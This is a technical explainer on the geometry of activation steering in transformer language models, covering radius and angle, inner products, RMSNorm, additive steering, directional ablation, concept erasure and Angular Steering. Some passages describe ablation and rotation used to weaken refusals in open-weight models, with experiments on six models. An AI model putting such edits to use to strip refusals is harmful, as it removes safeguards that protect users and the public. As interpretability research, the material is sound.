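In transformers, radius is most clearly linked to position. The first token in a prompt has an unusually large radius, but radius is a poor guide to position after that. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in most of the instruction-tuned models they tested, the mean radius at a given layer hardly changed from one position to the next during text generation.

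Length also affects how certain a prediction is, as the confidence neurons in GPT-2 show. This is a reason to be careful about changing length when steering, even if length doesn't encode sentiment or truthfulness.

### Which inner product defines the angle?

Everything so far has used the ordinary Euclidean inner product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. There are many others. Any symmetric matrix $M$ that gives every nonzero vector a positive length defines one:

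$$\langle a, b \rangle_M = a^\top M b, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{\langle a, b \rangle_M}{\sqrt{\langle a, a \rangle_M \, \langle b, b \rangle_M}}$$

In the Euclidean case, $M$ is the identity matrix $I$, and $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles. If $M$ instead weights the first coordinate four times as much as the second, the inner product of the two vectors is $4 - 1 = 3$, each has length $\sqrt{5}$, and the angle between them is 53 degrees.

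*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by how much geometric structure they require. Taking the difference between two groups' means requires no inner product. A cosine requires an inner product, but the inner product's overall scale doesn't matter. A length requires an inner product with a fixed scale.

The unit-vector probes give stronger evidence than the radius-only probes, because dividing an activation by its length preserves its direction however length is measured. The finding that length carries no concept was shown only for Euclidean length. Suppose positive reviews have a component of 10 along some direction and negative reviews have a component of 2. An inner product that gave this direction enough weight would make the positive activations longer, and radius would then predict sentiment very well.

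Park and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours the Euclidean choice. A language model gives token $y$ after text $x$ a probability

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\big)$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the model's final vector for the text and $\gamma(y)$ is a learned vector for the token, called its unembedding. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$. The two changes cancel:

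$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top (A\gamma) = \lambda^\top A^{-1} A \gamma = \lambda^\top \gamma$$

Every probability stays the same, but the angles between the unembeddings change. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't determine the angles.

To choose among the possibilities, Park and colleagues add a requirement about meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. Assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at a simple candidate, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings:

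$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

The requirement determines $M$ only up to $d$ free parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the space. Park and colleagues set all of these parameters to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing the values.

They tested this inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. They also used the inner product to construct steering vectors. After "Long live the", adding the vector for male to female changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". In a broader test, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king".

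Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2-7B were close to perpendicular under the Euclidean inner product as well as the causal one, although the causal one did better. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still captured the relationships between concepts, but the Euclidean one did not.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that near-perpendicularity doesn't prove much. They took the code from a follow-up paper that uses the same inner product and reran it on different concepts. Joy and sadness came out perpendicular, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. So did categories filled with random objects, and concepts in a model whose unembeddings were random numbers.

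The likely reason is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 0.02. The causal inner product strengthens the effect because it equalizes the unembeddings' variance across directions. The related verb forms in LLaMA-2 show that some structure survives. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) reports that language concepts in three multilingual models are largely separable under this inner product, but such a finding is informative only if the separation exceeds what random directions would show.

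### What RMSNorm adds

Park and colleagues make their argument about the last step of the model, and they say they don't address intermediate layers. Steering usually happens in those layers, where the activation still has to pass through normalization. RMSNorm divides the activation by its Euclidean length, which greatly restricts the choice of inner product.

Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for compressing language models, give a short proof of the key fact. An orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates or reflects vectors, doesn't change their Euclidean length. Leaving the gain aside, it therefore makes no difference whether one rotates before or after normalizing:

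$$\text{RMSNorm}(Qh) = Q\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)$$

This makes it possible to rotate the entire residual stream without changing what the model computes. One first folds each gain into the weight matrix that follows it, then adjusts the matrices so that each module undoes the rotation on its input and applies it to its output. The rotation changes the activations' coordinates but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

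The trick fails for most other matrices. For a general invertible $A$,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(Ah) = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert Ah \rVert}\,A\,\text{RMSNorm}(h)$$

If $A$ doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, the extra factor is 1/2 for the activation $(1, 0)$ and 1 for $(0, 1)$. Because the factor differs between activations, no fixed change to the next weight matrix can correct for it. The factor is the same for every activation only if $A$ is an orthogonal matrix times a constant, and such matrices preserve all Euclidean angles.

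A numerical check in *KroQuant* (2026) agrees with the proof. After a random rotation in 64 dimensions, RMSNorm's output differed from the expected result by at most 0.0000017, which is rounding error. LayerNorm's error was on the order of 1, because subtracting the mean treats the uniform vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ differently from all others. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that *SliceGPT* avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which turns a LayerNorm model into an equivalent RMSNorm model, to which the same argument applies.

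So the Euclidean angle between two activations in the residual stream is a property of the model, not of the choice of coordinates. An activation's absolute length is less firmly fixed, since doubling the whole residual stream would give the same outputs (ignoring the tiny constant in RMSNorm), but the ratio between two lengths is fixed. Rotation needs only these angles and ratios.

The angle between two keys in an attention layer is partly arbitrary, unlike the angle between two activations in the residual stream. Attention compares a query and a key by their dot product, and Yao and colleagues point out that one can transform the queries by almost any matrix and then change the keys to keep every dot product the same.

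RMSNorm also does not guarantee that equal angles correspond to equal changes in meaning. The weight matrix after each normalization stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a module may respond strongly to one 30-degree turn and barely at all to another. The Gemma-2B unembeddings show that independent concepts need not be at right angles.

In steering toward a concept direction, the choice of inner product mainly affects how many degrees a turn of a given strength measures. The shortest turn from an activation to the concept direction passes through the same intermediate directions under every inner product, because they are all mixtures of the two vectors with positive weights. The angles between these directions do change, so under a different inner product, a 30-degree turn might measure 20 degrees for one activation and 45 for another.

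## What do adding a vector and removing a direction do to angle and length?

Additive steering and directional ablation both move an activation along a straight line parallel to the concept direction. This changes the activation's angle to that direction and usually its length. Trigonometry gives exact formulas for both changes, which explain why a coefficient that suits one token or model can be far too strong or too weak for another.

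### Adding a vector

Take an activation $h$ with radius $r$ and concept score $c$, the cosine of its angle to the unit concept direction $d$. It splits into a part along $d$ and a part across it:

$$h = r\left(c\,d + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v\right)$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector at right angles to $d$. Adding $\alpha d$ changes only the part along $d$:

$$h' = (rc + \alpha)\,d + r\sqrt{1-c^2}\;v$$

Pythagoras's theorem gives the new radius, and dividing the part along $d$ by that radius gives the new concept score:

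$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}, \qquad c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{r'}$$

For an activation with a radius of 100 and a concept score of 0.1, the results are:

| Coefficient $\alpha$ | Concept score | Angle to $d$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 84.3° | 100 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 58.9° | 116 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 42.1° | 148 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 13.6° | 422 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 7.0° | 816 |

Adding the first 50 units turns the activation by 25 degrees and lengthens it by 16%. Going from 400 to 800 units turns it by less than 7 more degrees and nearly doubles its length. As the coefficient increases, the angle to the added vector approaches zero but never reaches it, while the length grows without limit. A negative coefficient turns the activation the other way, toward 180 degrees, which it also never reaches. Vu and Nguyen therefore describe addition with the length held fixed as a rotation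 of less than 180 degrees.

A coefficient equal to the radius halves the angle, here from 84.3 to 42.1 degrees. Coefficients several times larger than the radius mostly add length. At $\alpha = 400$ the activation is 4.2 times as long as before, so each later module changes its direction less than a quarter as much as usual.

The angle depends on $\alpha$ and $r$ only through their ratio $\alpha / r$, so the same coefficient turns short activations further than long ones. With $\alpha = 50$ and a starting score of 0.1, an activation of radius 50 turns by 42 degrees, one of radius 200 by 14 degrees and one of radius 1,000 by 3 degrees. How much this matters depends on the spread of radii. For tokens that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generates, the radius has a coefficient of variation of 12.5%. If the mean radius were 100, activations one standard deviation below and above it would turn by 28 and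 23 degrees. With the 52.7% spread of Gemma-2-9B-it's last prompt tokens, they would turn by 44 and 18 degrees.

How far an activation turns also depends on its starting angle. At a radius of 100, the same coefficient of 50 turns an activation with a score of −0.5 by 30 degrees, but one with a score of 0.9 by only 9 degrees.

Aparin and Gaintseva observed this unevenness when they tuned a single coefficient for each model until the average concept score hit a target. The scores of individual tokens still varied widely around that target. The coefficient they needed also differed greatly between models, and for Gemma they had to search a much wider range. Since radii grow with depth, the same problem arises within a single model when steering at several layers. Vu and Nguyen tuned a separate coefficient for each layer when they used addition as a baseline.

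### Small steps

For a small coefficient, the formulas simplify to

$$\text{turn} \approx \frac{\alpha}{r}\sqrt{1-c^2} \text{ radians}, \qquad r' - r \approx \alpha c + \frac{\alpha^2}{2r}(1-c^2)$$

If the activation is nearly perpendicular to the concept direction, $c$ is close to zero, and adding the vector turns the activation by about $\alpha / r$ radians and changes its length by about $\alpha^2 / 2r$. Halving the coefficient halves the turn but cuts the change in length to a quarter, so the change in length is negligible for small steps.

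With $c = 0$, a radius of 100 and a coefficient of 5, addition turns the activation by 2.86 degrees and lengthens it by 0.12%. Rotation by $\alpha / r = 0.05$ radians also turns it by 2.86 degrees but doesn't change its length, so the two edits are nearly identical. The difference grows with the coefficient. At 50, addition turns the activation by 26.6 degrees and makes it 12% longer, while rotation turns it by 28.6 degrees. At 100, addition turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, while rotation turns it by 57 degrees.

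Steering in a straight line can work well even if activations lie near a curved surface, because the curve hardly matters over short distances, just as a flat map of a town is accurate despite the curve of the Earth. Experiments at low strength therefore provide little evidence about whether rotation is better than addition, since both methods produce almost the same activation.

The agreement depends on $c$ being small. At $c = 0.6$, adding the vector with a coefficient of 5 lengthens an activation of radius 100 by about 3%, because part of the added vector points along the activation. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but a concept direction is not random, so the concept scores are worth measuring before relying on the approximation.

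Small steps at many layers can also add up to a large one. If we ignore what the modules add in between, 20 additions of 5 have the same effect as one addition of 100. They take the activation in the table above to an angle of 42 degrees and a radius of 148. Restoring the length after each addition instead gives an angle of 37 degrees and a radius of 100.

### Restoring the length after addition

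Norm restoration keeps the turn and undoes the change in length. After adding the vector, one rescales the result:

$$h'' = r\,\frac{h + \alpha d}{\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert}$$

An early example is In-Context Vectors, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023 to replace worked examples in the prompt. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) groups it with methods that build a steering vector from differences in activations between positive and negative demonstrations.

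Restoring the activation's length after an edit in the residual stream doesn't change the next module's input. Vu and Nguyen go further and argue that RMSNorm makes any earlier edit "effectively norm-preserving", but the skip path still carries the extra length, which makes the activation harder to rotate.

Restoring the activation's original length gives later modules back their usual influence, but it also shrinks the parts of the activation unrelated to the concept. For the activation with a radius of 100 and a score of 0.1, the part perpendicular to the concept direction has a length of 99.5, both before and after a vector is added. Restoring the original length cuts this to 67 at $\alpha = 100$ and to 24 at $\alpha = 400$, so later modules can overwrite this part more easily. In practice, Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring the length after adding a fixed vector changed the models'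 behaviour very little.

Restoring the length matters much more when editing the normalized copy of the activation, as Vu and Nguyen do. The module applies its weights to that copy without normalizing it again, so nothing corrects a change in length. An addition that lengthened the copy by 48% would give the module a far longer input than any it received in training.

### Choosing the coefficient to reach a given score

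Instead of picking a coefficient and accepting whatever angle results, one can pick a target concept score $\gamma$ and solve for the coefficient. An activation has score $\gamma$ when the ratio of its part along $d$ to its part across $d$ is $\gamma / \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. After addition, that ratio is

$$\frac{rc + \alpha}{r\sqrt{1-c^2}} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}$$

The coefficient is therefore the component along $d$ that the target requires, minus the component already there:

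$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\; r\sqrt{1-c^2} \;-\; rc$$

Aparin and Gaintseva use this formula to compute a separate coefficient for every token, so that all tokens end with the same score. The new radius is $r\sqrt{(1-c^2)/(1-\gamma^2)}$. For the same activation as before, with radius 100 and score 0.1:

| Target score $\gamma$ | Coefficient $\alpha$ | New radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 104 |
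| 0.5 | 47 | 115 |
| 0.7 | 88 | 139 |
| 0.9 | 195 | 228 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 705 |

The required coefficient rises steeply near a score of 1, where almost all of the activation has to point along the concept direction.

The formula can also give a negative coefficient. An activation with radius 100 and a score of 0.8 needs $\alpha = -45$ to reach a target of 0.5. Someone steering toward cheerfulness would then make the most cheerful tokens less cheerful, unless they skipped tokens already above the target.

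Rescaling an activation to its original length after a matched addition gives exactly the same result as rotating the activation along the shortest arc to the target score. Without the rescaling, the matched addition differs from the rotation only in length, so comparing the two can test whether length matters.

### Removing a direction

Setting the target score to zero gives $\alpha = -rc$, which is directional ablation. It removes the part along $d$ and leaves

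$$h' = r\sqrt{1-c^2}\;v$$

The activation ends up at exactly 90 degrees to the concept direction, whatever its original angle, and its radius shrinks by the factor $\sqrt{1-c^2}$:

| Original score $c$ | Turn | Loss of length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9° | 20% |
| 0.9 | 64.2° | 56% |

As with small additions, when $c$ is small, ablation rotates the activation by an angle roughly proportional to $c$ and shortens it by an amount roughly proportional to $c^2$. If an activation contains little of the concept, ablation therefore rotates it slightly and barely changes its length.

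If $c$ is negative, ablation turns the activation toward the concept direction. For example, removing the cheerfulness direction from a gloomy token's activation might raise its cheerfulness score from −0.3 to 0. Vu and Nguyen see this as a weakness of ablation, because an activation that points away from a concept direction can have a meaning of its own.

People have also used ablation to weaken refusals in open-weight models, but the geometry is the same for any concept.

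### Restoring the length after ablation

Norm-preserving ablation divides the result by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which restores the original radius and gives $r v$. As with addition in the residual stream, the next module receives the same input with or without this step. Without it, however, later modules can turn the activation more strongly, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The increase is half a percent at $c = 0.1$, which is surely too little to matter, but 25% at $c = 0.6$ and 129% at $c = 0.9$.

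An experiment in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates what can happen when the removed part is large. It deleted the four largest coordinates from the input of every full-attention layer in two small models. One version then normalized the input as usual, which scaled up the remaining coordinates to restore the standard length. The other divided by the length from before the deletion, so the remaining coordinates kept their values and the input was shorter than normal.

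The 340-million-parameter model's average score on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% when the remaining coordinates were stretched, and to 15.2% when they kept their values. Stretching hurt the 1.3-billion-parameter model less than leaving the values alone, with its score falling from 47.1% to 28.9% with stretching and 22.3% without. How the length was handled considerably changed the size of the loss, but neither choice was better for both models or prevented most of the loss. Massive coordinates are an extreme case, and a concept direction normally holds a much smaller share of an activation's length.

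There is one more reason to restore the length, which applies to models whose activations lie on an exact sphere. If every activation had a radius of 100 before ablation, its radius afterwards would give away how much had been removed. A radius of 99.5 would mean that the original score was 0.1 or −0.1, and a radius of 80 would mean 0.6 or −0.6:

$$|c| = \sqrt{1 - (r'/r)^2}$$

Removing a direction shortens a vector by an amount that depends on the size of its component along that direction, but not on the sign. If cheerful texts scored 0.3 on a cheerfulness direction and gloomy ones −0.3, their vectors would shrink by the same amount, and length would not distinguish them. But if cheerful texts scored 0.6 and neutral ones 0.1, length would separate them perfectly even after the direction was removed. Restoring the vectors to their original length removes this difference.

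In an ordinary transformer, radii vary by 10% or more before any edit. A 0.5% decrease in radius is too small to distinguish from that variation, and a 20% decrease would be only weak evidence of an edit.

### Other ways to remove a concept

Zero is not always a natural value for the part along $d$. If ordinary text has an average component of 30 along the direction, removing it altogether takes every activation somewhere unusual. Ablation to the mean replaces the component with its average $m$ instead:

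$$h' = h - (d \cdot h - m)\,d$$

For an activation with radius 100 and a component of 60 along the direction, this gives a radius of 85 and a score of 0.35, compared with a radius of 80 and a score of 0 for ordinary ablation.

Reflection subtracts the component twice, $h' = h - 2(d \cdot h)\,d$. This turns a score of $c$ into $-c$ and leaves the length unchanged, so no restoration is needed. The concept remains just as easy to detect, because cheerful and gloomy activations have swapped sides along $d$. Other multiples are also possible, such as subtracting half the component, which is a form of partial ablation.

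Linear concept erasure aims to edit activations so that no linear predictor can guess the concept from them with a lower average loss than the best predictor that always gives the same answer. This condition is called linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that it holds exactly when the groups with and without the concept have equal mean activations.

Ordinary ablation already meets this requirement on the data used to find $d$ if $d$ is the difference in means. The two means differ only along $d$, so removing that component makes them equal. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) call this procedure mean projection and list it among the methods guaranteed to meet the requirement.

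LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, achieves the same guarantee with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a concept with two groups, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,d, \qquad w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} d}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE still moves each activation along $d$, like every other edit in this section, but the distance depends on all the coordinates. In effect, it replaces the component along $d$ with the value that a linear regression would predict from the rest of the activation. Since the rest has the same mean in both groups, so does the prediction.

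For example, let $d = (1, 0)$ and let the average activation be zero. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 2. The best linear prediction of the first coordinate from the second is then the second coordinate itself. Ablation moves the point $(3, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$, while LEACE moves it to $(1, 1)$. The mean squared change over the data is 4 for ablation and 2 for LEACE.

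LEACE changes activations less on average, but it can lengthen them, which ordinary ablation can never do. In the example, LEACE moves $(-1, 2)$ to $(2, 2)$, which increases the length from 2.2 to 2.8.

Holstege and colleagues add the requirement that removing one concept must leave the covariance between the activations and a second label unchanged. They first named their method SPLICE, then renamed it SPLINCE for the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The requirement helps when the concept and the label are related, for instance when one wants a model to stop assuming that plumbers are men but still know that a waitress is a woman.

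They tested this case by editing the last layer of three Llama models and measuring what made the models prefer "he" to "she". In Llama 2 7B before the edit, each extra point on a scale of stereotypes multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.59, and each point on a scale of factual gender multiplied them by 15.7. All three methods brought the stereotype figure down to about 0.8, where 1 would mean no effect. Their results for factual gender differed much more. The figure fell to 5.9 after an orthogonal projection equivalent to ordinary ablation and to 12.1 after LEACE, but rose to 24.3 after SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, the factual gender figure fell from 19.0 to 3.5, 7.7 and 13.4 respectively.

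The three methods removed the same direction, so these differences come entirely from how far each activation moved along it. SPLICE kept the most factual information in both models, although it made Llama 2 rely on factual gender more than before.

Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice of method does not matter for a new linear classifier trained on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights), because the classifier can compensate for any difference between the methods. Steering does not retrain a language model's later layers, so the choice does matter there. SPLICE can distort activations badly because it prioritizes preserving the second label over keeping the change small. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in middle layers, where most steering takes place.

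### Does erasure survive rescaling?

Linear guardedness depends on averages, and rescaling each activation by its own factor can change them. Suppose that after erasure, cheerful texts have a coordinate of 3 half the time and −1 the other half, while gloomy texts always have 1. Both groups have a mean of 1, so the coordinate doesn't help a linear predictor. If this is the only coordinate, rescaling every activation to length 1 changes the cheerful values to 1 and −1, with a mean of 0, and leaves the gloomy value at 1. The means now differ, so a linear classifier can again do better than guessing.

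Norm restoration and RMSNorm both rescale in this way, and the division by length may break the guarantee. The gain in RMSNorm does not break it, because the gain multiplies each coordinate by a factor that is the same for every token, and any fixed linear map keeps equal means equal.

Ordinary ablation sets the component along $d$ to zero for every token, and it stays zero when the activations are rescaled by any factor. A probe that measures only this component will not detect the concept, but a new probe trained on the rescaled activations may detect it in other components.

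Unlike ablation to zero, ablation to the mean can leave activations with different scores after normalization. Suppose two activations have radius 100, with components of 60 and 10 along $d$. Setting both components to 30 changes the radii to 85 and 104, so the scores after normalization are 0.35 and 0.29, and the activation that started with more of the concept still has more of it.

How much of the concept comes back depends on how much the factors vary. Norm restoration after ordinary ablation multiplies each activation by $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which stays between 1 and 1.005 if every score $c$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. RMSNorm divides by the whole length, which varies by more than 0.5% even in the thinnest shells researchers have measured. The guarantee would still hold exactly after RMSNorm if all the edited activations had the same length.

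A simple solution is to erase the concept directly after LayerNorm or RMSNorm. The edited vector then goes into a matrix multiplication, which preserves equal means, without first being divided by its length. Restoring the length after the edit would bring the problem back.

Even then, the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit and does not automatically extend to new text, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. It also applies only to linear predictors, and attention and MLPs are nonlinear, so they might still recover the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) warns that information about an erased concept can leak through a later classifier even when that classifier is log-linear, one of the simplest kinds in common use.

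Two groups with equal means overall can also have different means within subgroups. Suppose most holiday stories in a dataset are cheerful. Erasing cheerfulness makes the averages of all cheerful and all gloomy texts equal, but the averages of cheerful and gloomy holiday stories may still differ. He and colleagues tested for this with 85 pairs of facial attributes in celebrity photographs. After they applied LEACE, information about the erased attribute remained within the subgroups in all four vision models they studied.

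## How does steering by rotation in a fixed plane work?

Adding or ablating a concept direction moves an activation within the plane that contains both the activation and that direction, so the plane differs from token to token. Angular Steering (Vu and Nguyen, NeurIPS 2025) instead uses the same plane for every token and layer. It rotates the part of each activation that lies in that plane and leaves the rest unchanged. The user sets only the angle, between 0 and 360 degrees.

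### Building the plane

The first axis is a concept direction. Before each attention module and each MLP, Vu and Nguyen compute a candidate direction as a difference in means of the normalized activations. They keep the candidate with the highest average cosine to the others and scale it to length 1. If three candidates pointed at 0, 10 and 40 degrees, their average cosines to the other two would be 0.88, 0.93 and 0.82, so they would keep the one at 10 degrees.

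The second axis comes from a principal component analysis of the candidates, which finds the direction $p$ along which they differ most. Vu and Nguyen remove the part of $p$ that lies along the first axis $b_1$ and rescale the remainder:

$$b_2 = \frac{p - (p \cdot b_1)\,b_1}{\lVert p - (p \cdot b_1)\,b_1 \rVert}$$

Vu and Nguyen reason that the candidate directions are imperfect estimates of one underlying direction, so a plane that captures their variation should isolate the concept. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the candidates shift smoothly across this plane from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that this choice of plane is a heuristic and may not suit every behaviour or architecture.

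The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because $p$ and $-p$ describe the same axis. An angle of 90 degrees in one model may therefore correspond to 270 degrees in another.

### The rotation formula

Write an activation as its coordinates $x$ and $y$ in the plane plus a part $h_{\text{out}}$ perpendicular to the plane. The in-plane part has length $\rho = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. Angular Steering moves it to the target angle $\theta$ and keeps its length:

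$$h' = h_{\text{out}} + \rho\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

Suppose the in-plane part is $(3, 4)$ and the out-of-plane part has length 12. The in-plane length is 5 and the total length is 13. Rotating the in-plane part to a target angle of 0 degrees gives $(5, 0)$ and keeps the total length at 13. The concept score rises from 3/13 (0.23) to 5/13 (0.38).

No angle can raise this activation's score any further. The score after rotation is $(\rho / r)\cos\theta$, where $r$ is the radius, so it can't exceed $\rho / r$, the share of the activation's length that lies in the plane. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this restriction makes Angular Steering too weak in some models, since a fixed plane makes it hard to reach a chosen cosine with the concept direction.

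The whole activation also turns by less than its in-plane part. In the example, the in-plane part turns by 53 degrees and the whole activation by 20. If the in-plane part were only a tenth as long as the activation, rotating it by 180 degrees would turn the activation by only 11.5 degrees. Using angles removes the dependence on radius that makes additive coefficients hard to transfer, but in a fixed plane, the effect of a given angle depends on how much of each activation lies in the plane.

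Vu and Nguyen present the full circle as an advantage over earlier methods, which cover only 0 to 180 degrees. But the other half of the circle adds no new concept scores, because $\cos\theta$ is the same at 60 and 300 degrees, for example. The two settings differ only in the sign of the component along the second axis, so the extra half is useful only if that axis affects behaviour.

### Rotating to an angle or by an angle

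The formula above rotates the in-plane part *to* an angle. One can also rotate it *by* an angle $\phi$, which is what the word "rotation" usually means:

$$h' = h_{\text{out}} + (x\cos\phi - y\sin\phi)\,b_1 + (x\sin\phi + y\cos\phi)\,b_2$$

Vu and Nguyen describe both operations and use rotation to an angle. The table shows what each does to the in-plane parts of two tokens, one leaning toward the concept and one leaning away from it:

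| Setting | Token at (3, 4) | Token at (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| To 0° | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| By 0° | (3, 4) | (−3, 4) |
| To 90° | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| By 90° | (−4, 3) | (−4, −3) |

Rotation to an angle discards each token's original in-plane angle, so within the plane the two tokens can then differ only in length. Rotation by an angle keeps every difference between tokens, but its effect on the concept depends on where each token started. For example, turning both tokens by 180 degrees would make the cheerful one gloomy and the gloomy one cheerful.

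### Does the formula preserve length?

Rotation to an angle sometimes produces gibberish. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, attribute this to the formula, which they believe changes the length of activations and so pushes them outside the model's usual range. They use rotation by an angle instead.

Their proof considers a target of 0 degrees, where they expect the activation to stay the same. They correctly show that this happens only if $y = 0$ and $x \geq 0$. From this they conclude that the length changes in every other case, which doesn't follow, because different vectors can have the same length, as $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ do.

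Pythagoras's theorem settles the matter for every angle:

$$\lVert h' \rVert^2 = \lVert h_{\text{out}} \rVert^2 + \rho^2(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe Angular Steering as preserving the overall norm. Dang and Ngo's proof applies to the exact formula, and rounding in code could change the norm slightly.

The gibberish therefore needs a different explanation. One possible explanation is that the rotation discards each token's original angle in the plane, so every token has the same direction within the plane at every layer. Preserving length also doesn't guarantee fluency, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that strict norm preservation can greatly increase perplexity at large angles.

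### Editing only some tokens

Adaptive Angular Steering applies the same formula only to activations with a positive component along the concept direction. With a target of 180 degrees, the token at $(3, 4)$ moves to $(-5, 0)$, while the token at $(-3, 4)$ stays where it is. Vu and Nguyen use this variant for most of their experiments.

The rule works better for reducing a concept than for increasing it. Steering toward cheerfulness with a target of 0 degrees, for example, would strengthen the tokens that were already cheerful and leave the gloomy ones unchanged, unless the test were reversed. The rule also treats nearly identical tokens near the boundary very differently. An in-plane part of $(0.1, 5)$ would jump to about $(-5, 0)$, while $(-0.1, 5)$ would not move.

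### Where the rotation happens

Vu and Nguyen rotate the output of the normalization step before each attention module and MLP. If $R$ stands for the rotation, each half of a block computes

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + f(R(\text{Norm}(h)))$$

The skip path carries the unrotated $h$, so the rotation affects later layers only through the module's output. The method therefore has to rotate again before every module.

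Rotating the modules' inputs avoids one failure of additive steering, in which a large added vector overwhelms the rest of the residual stream. The rotated input is never added to the residual stream, so no angle can make the concept direction itself dominate the prediction. The modules can still produce bad outputs from rotated inputs, especially because the rotation comes after the normalization layer's gain and can move a vector off the ellipsoid of normal inputs.

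Vu and Nguyen compute the target vector and the projection onto the plane in advance. In their tests, the edit slowed text generation by 0.2% to 3.8%.

### Behaviour around the circle

Two experiments steered emotions, using ordinary instructions as prompts and a second model to score the emotion of the replies. When the concept was sadness versus happiness, 0 degrees corresponded to sadness. At that angle, the model said it was "just numb" when asked how it was feeling. At 100 degrees it described sunshine and contentment, and at 230 degrees it said it was "absolutely fabulous and full of joy".

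The happiness score rose gradually from 0 to 140 degrees, stayed high, and then fell between 290 and 310 degrees. If only the component along the concept direction mattered, the fall would mirror the rise, lasting from 220 to 360 degrees. So the second axis also influences behaviour, though it's unclear what it represents. The anger score also changed gradually at first, staying high up to 50 degrees, falling between 60 and 120, and remaining low until 180. Vu and Nguyen report no perplexity or benchmark scores for the emotion experiments, and no comparison with addition.

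Most of their other experiments concern refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, moving the target around the circle in steps of 10 degrees. Refusal was strong on one side of the circle and weak on the opposite side, with gradual transitions between them. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B-it.

Steering mostly preserved the models' general abilities. Vu and Nguyen tested them with tinyBenchmarks, a suite that shortens common tests to about 100 questions each, and found scores near or above the unsteered level around most of the circle. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose scores dropped on every test over about a third of the circle. Its arithmetic score fell partly because it often gave the right answer in the wrong format.

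Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models had more serious trouble, often writing incoherent text across a wide arc of the circle. Given English prompts, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced fragments in various languages and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mainly in Chinese. Vu and Nguyen suspect that small models store several features in overlapping directions, so the plane contains more than the intended concept. Output perplexity only partly reflected the incoherence. It stayed well above normal over more than half the circle for Qwen but was closer to normal for Llama. With the adaptive rule, perplexity was lower and steadier.

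### The random-plane control

To check that the choice of plane matters, Vu and Nguyen repeated the refusal experiment with a plane spanned by two random directions. Rotating in this plane barely changed the behavior of five of the six models. The sixth, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, behaved erratically, and much of its output was incoherent or irrelevant.

This control is weaker than it looks because a random plane contains very little of an activation. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random plane would typically hold about 2% of an activation's length, and even a half-turn within the plane would turn the activation by only about 2.5 degrees. A plane built from a concept direction probably contains more, so the random rotations were probably much smaller edits. A fairer control would use unrelated planes that hold as much of the activation as the concept plane does.

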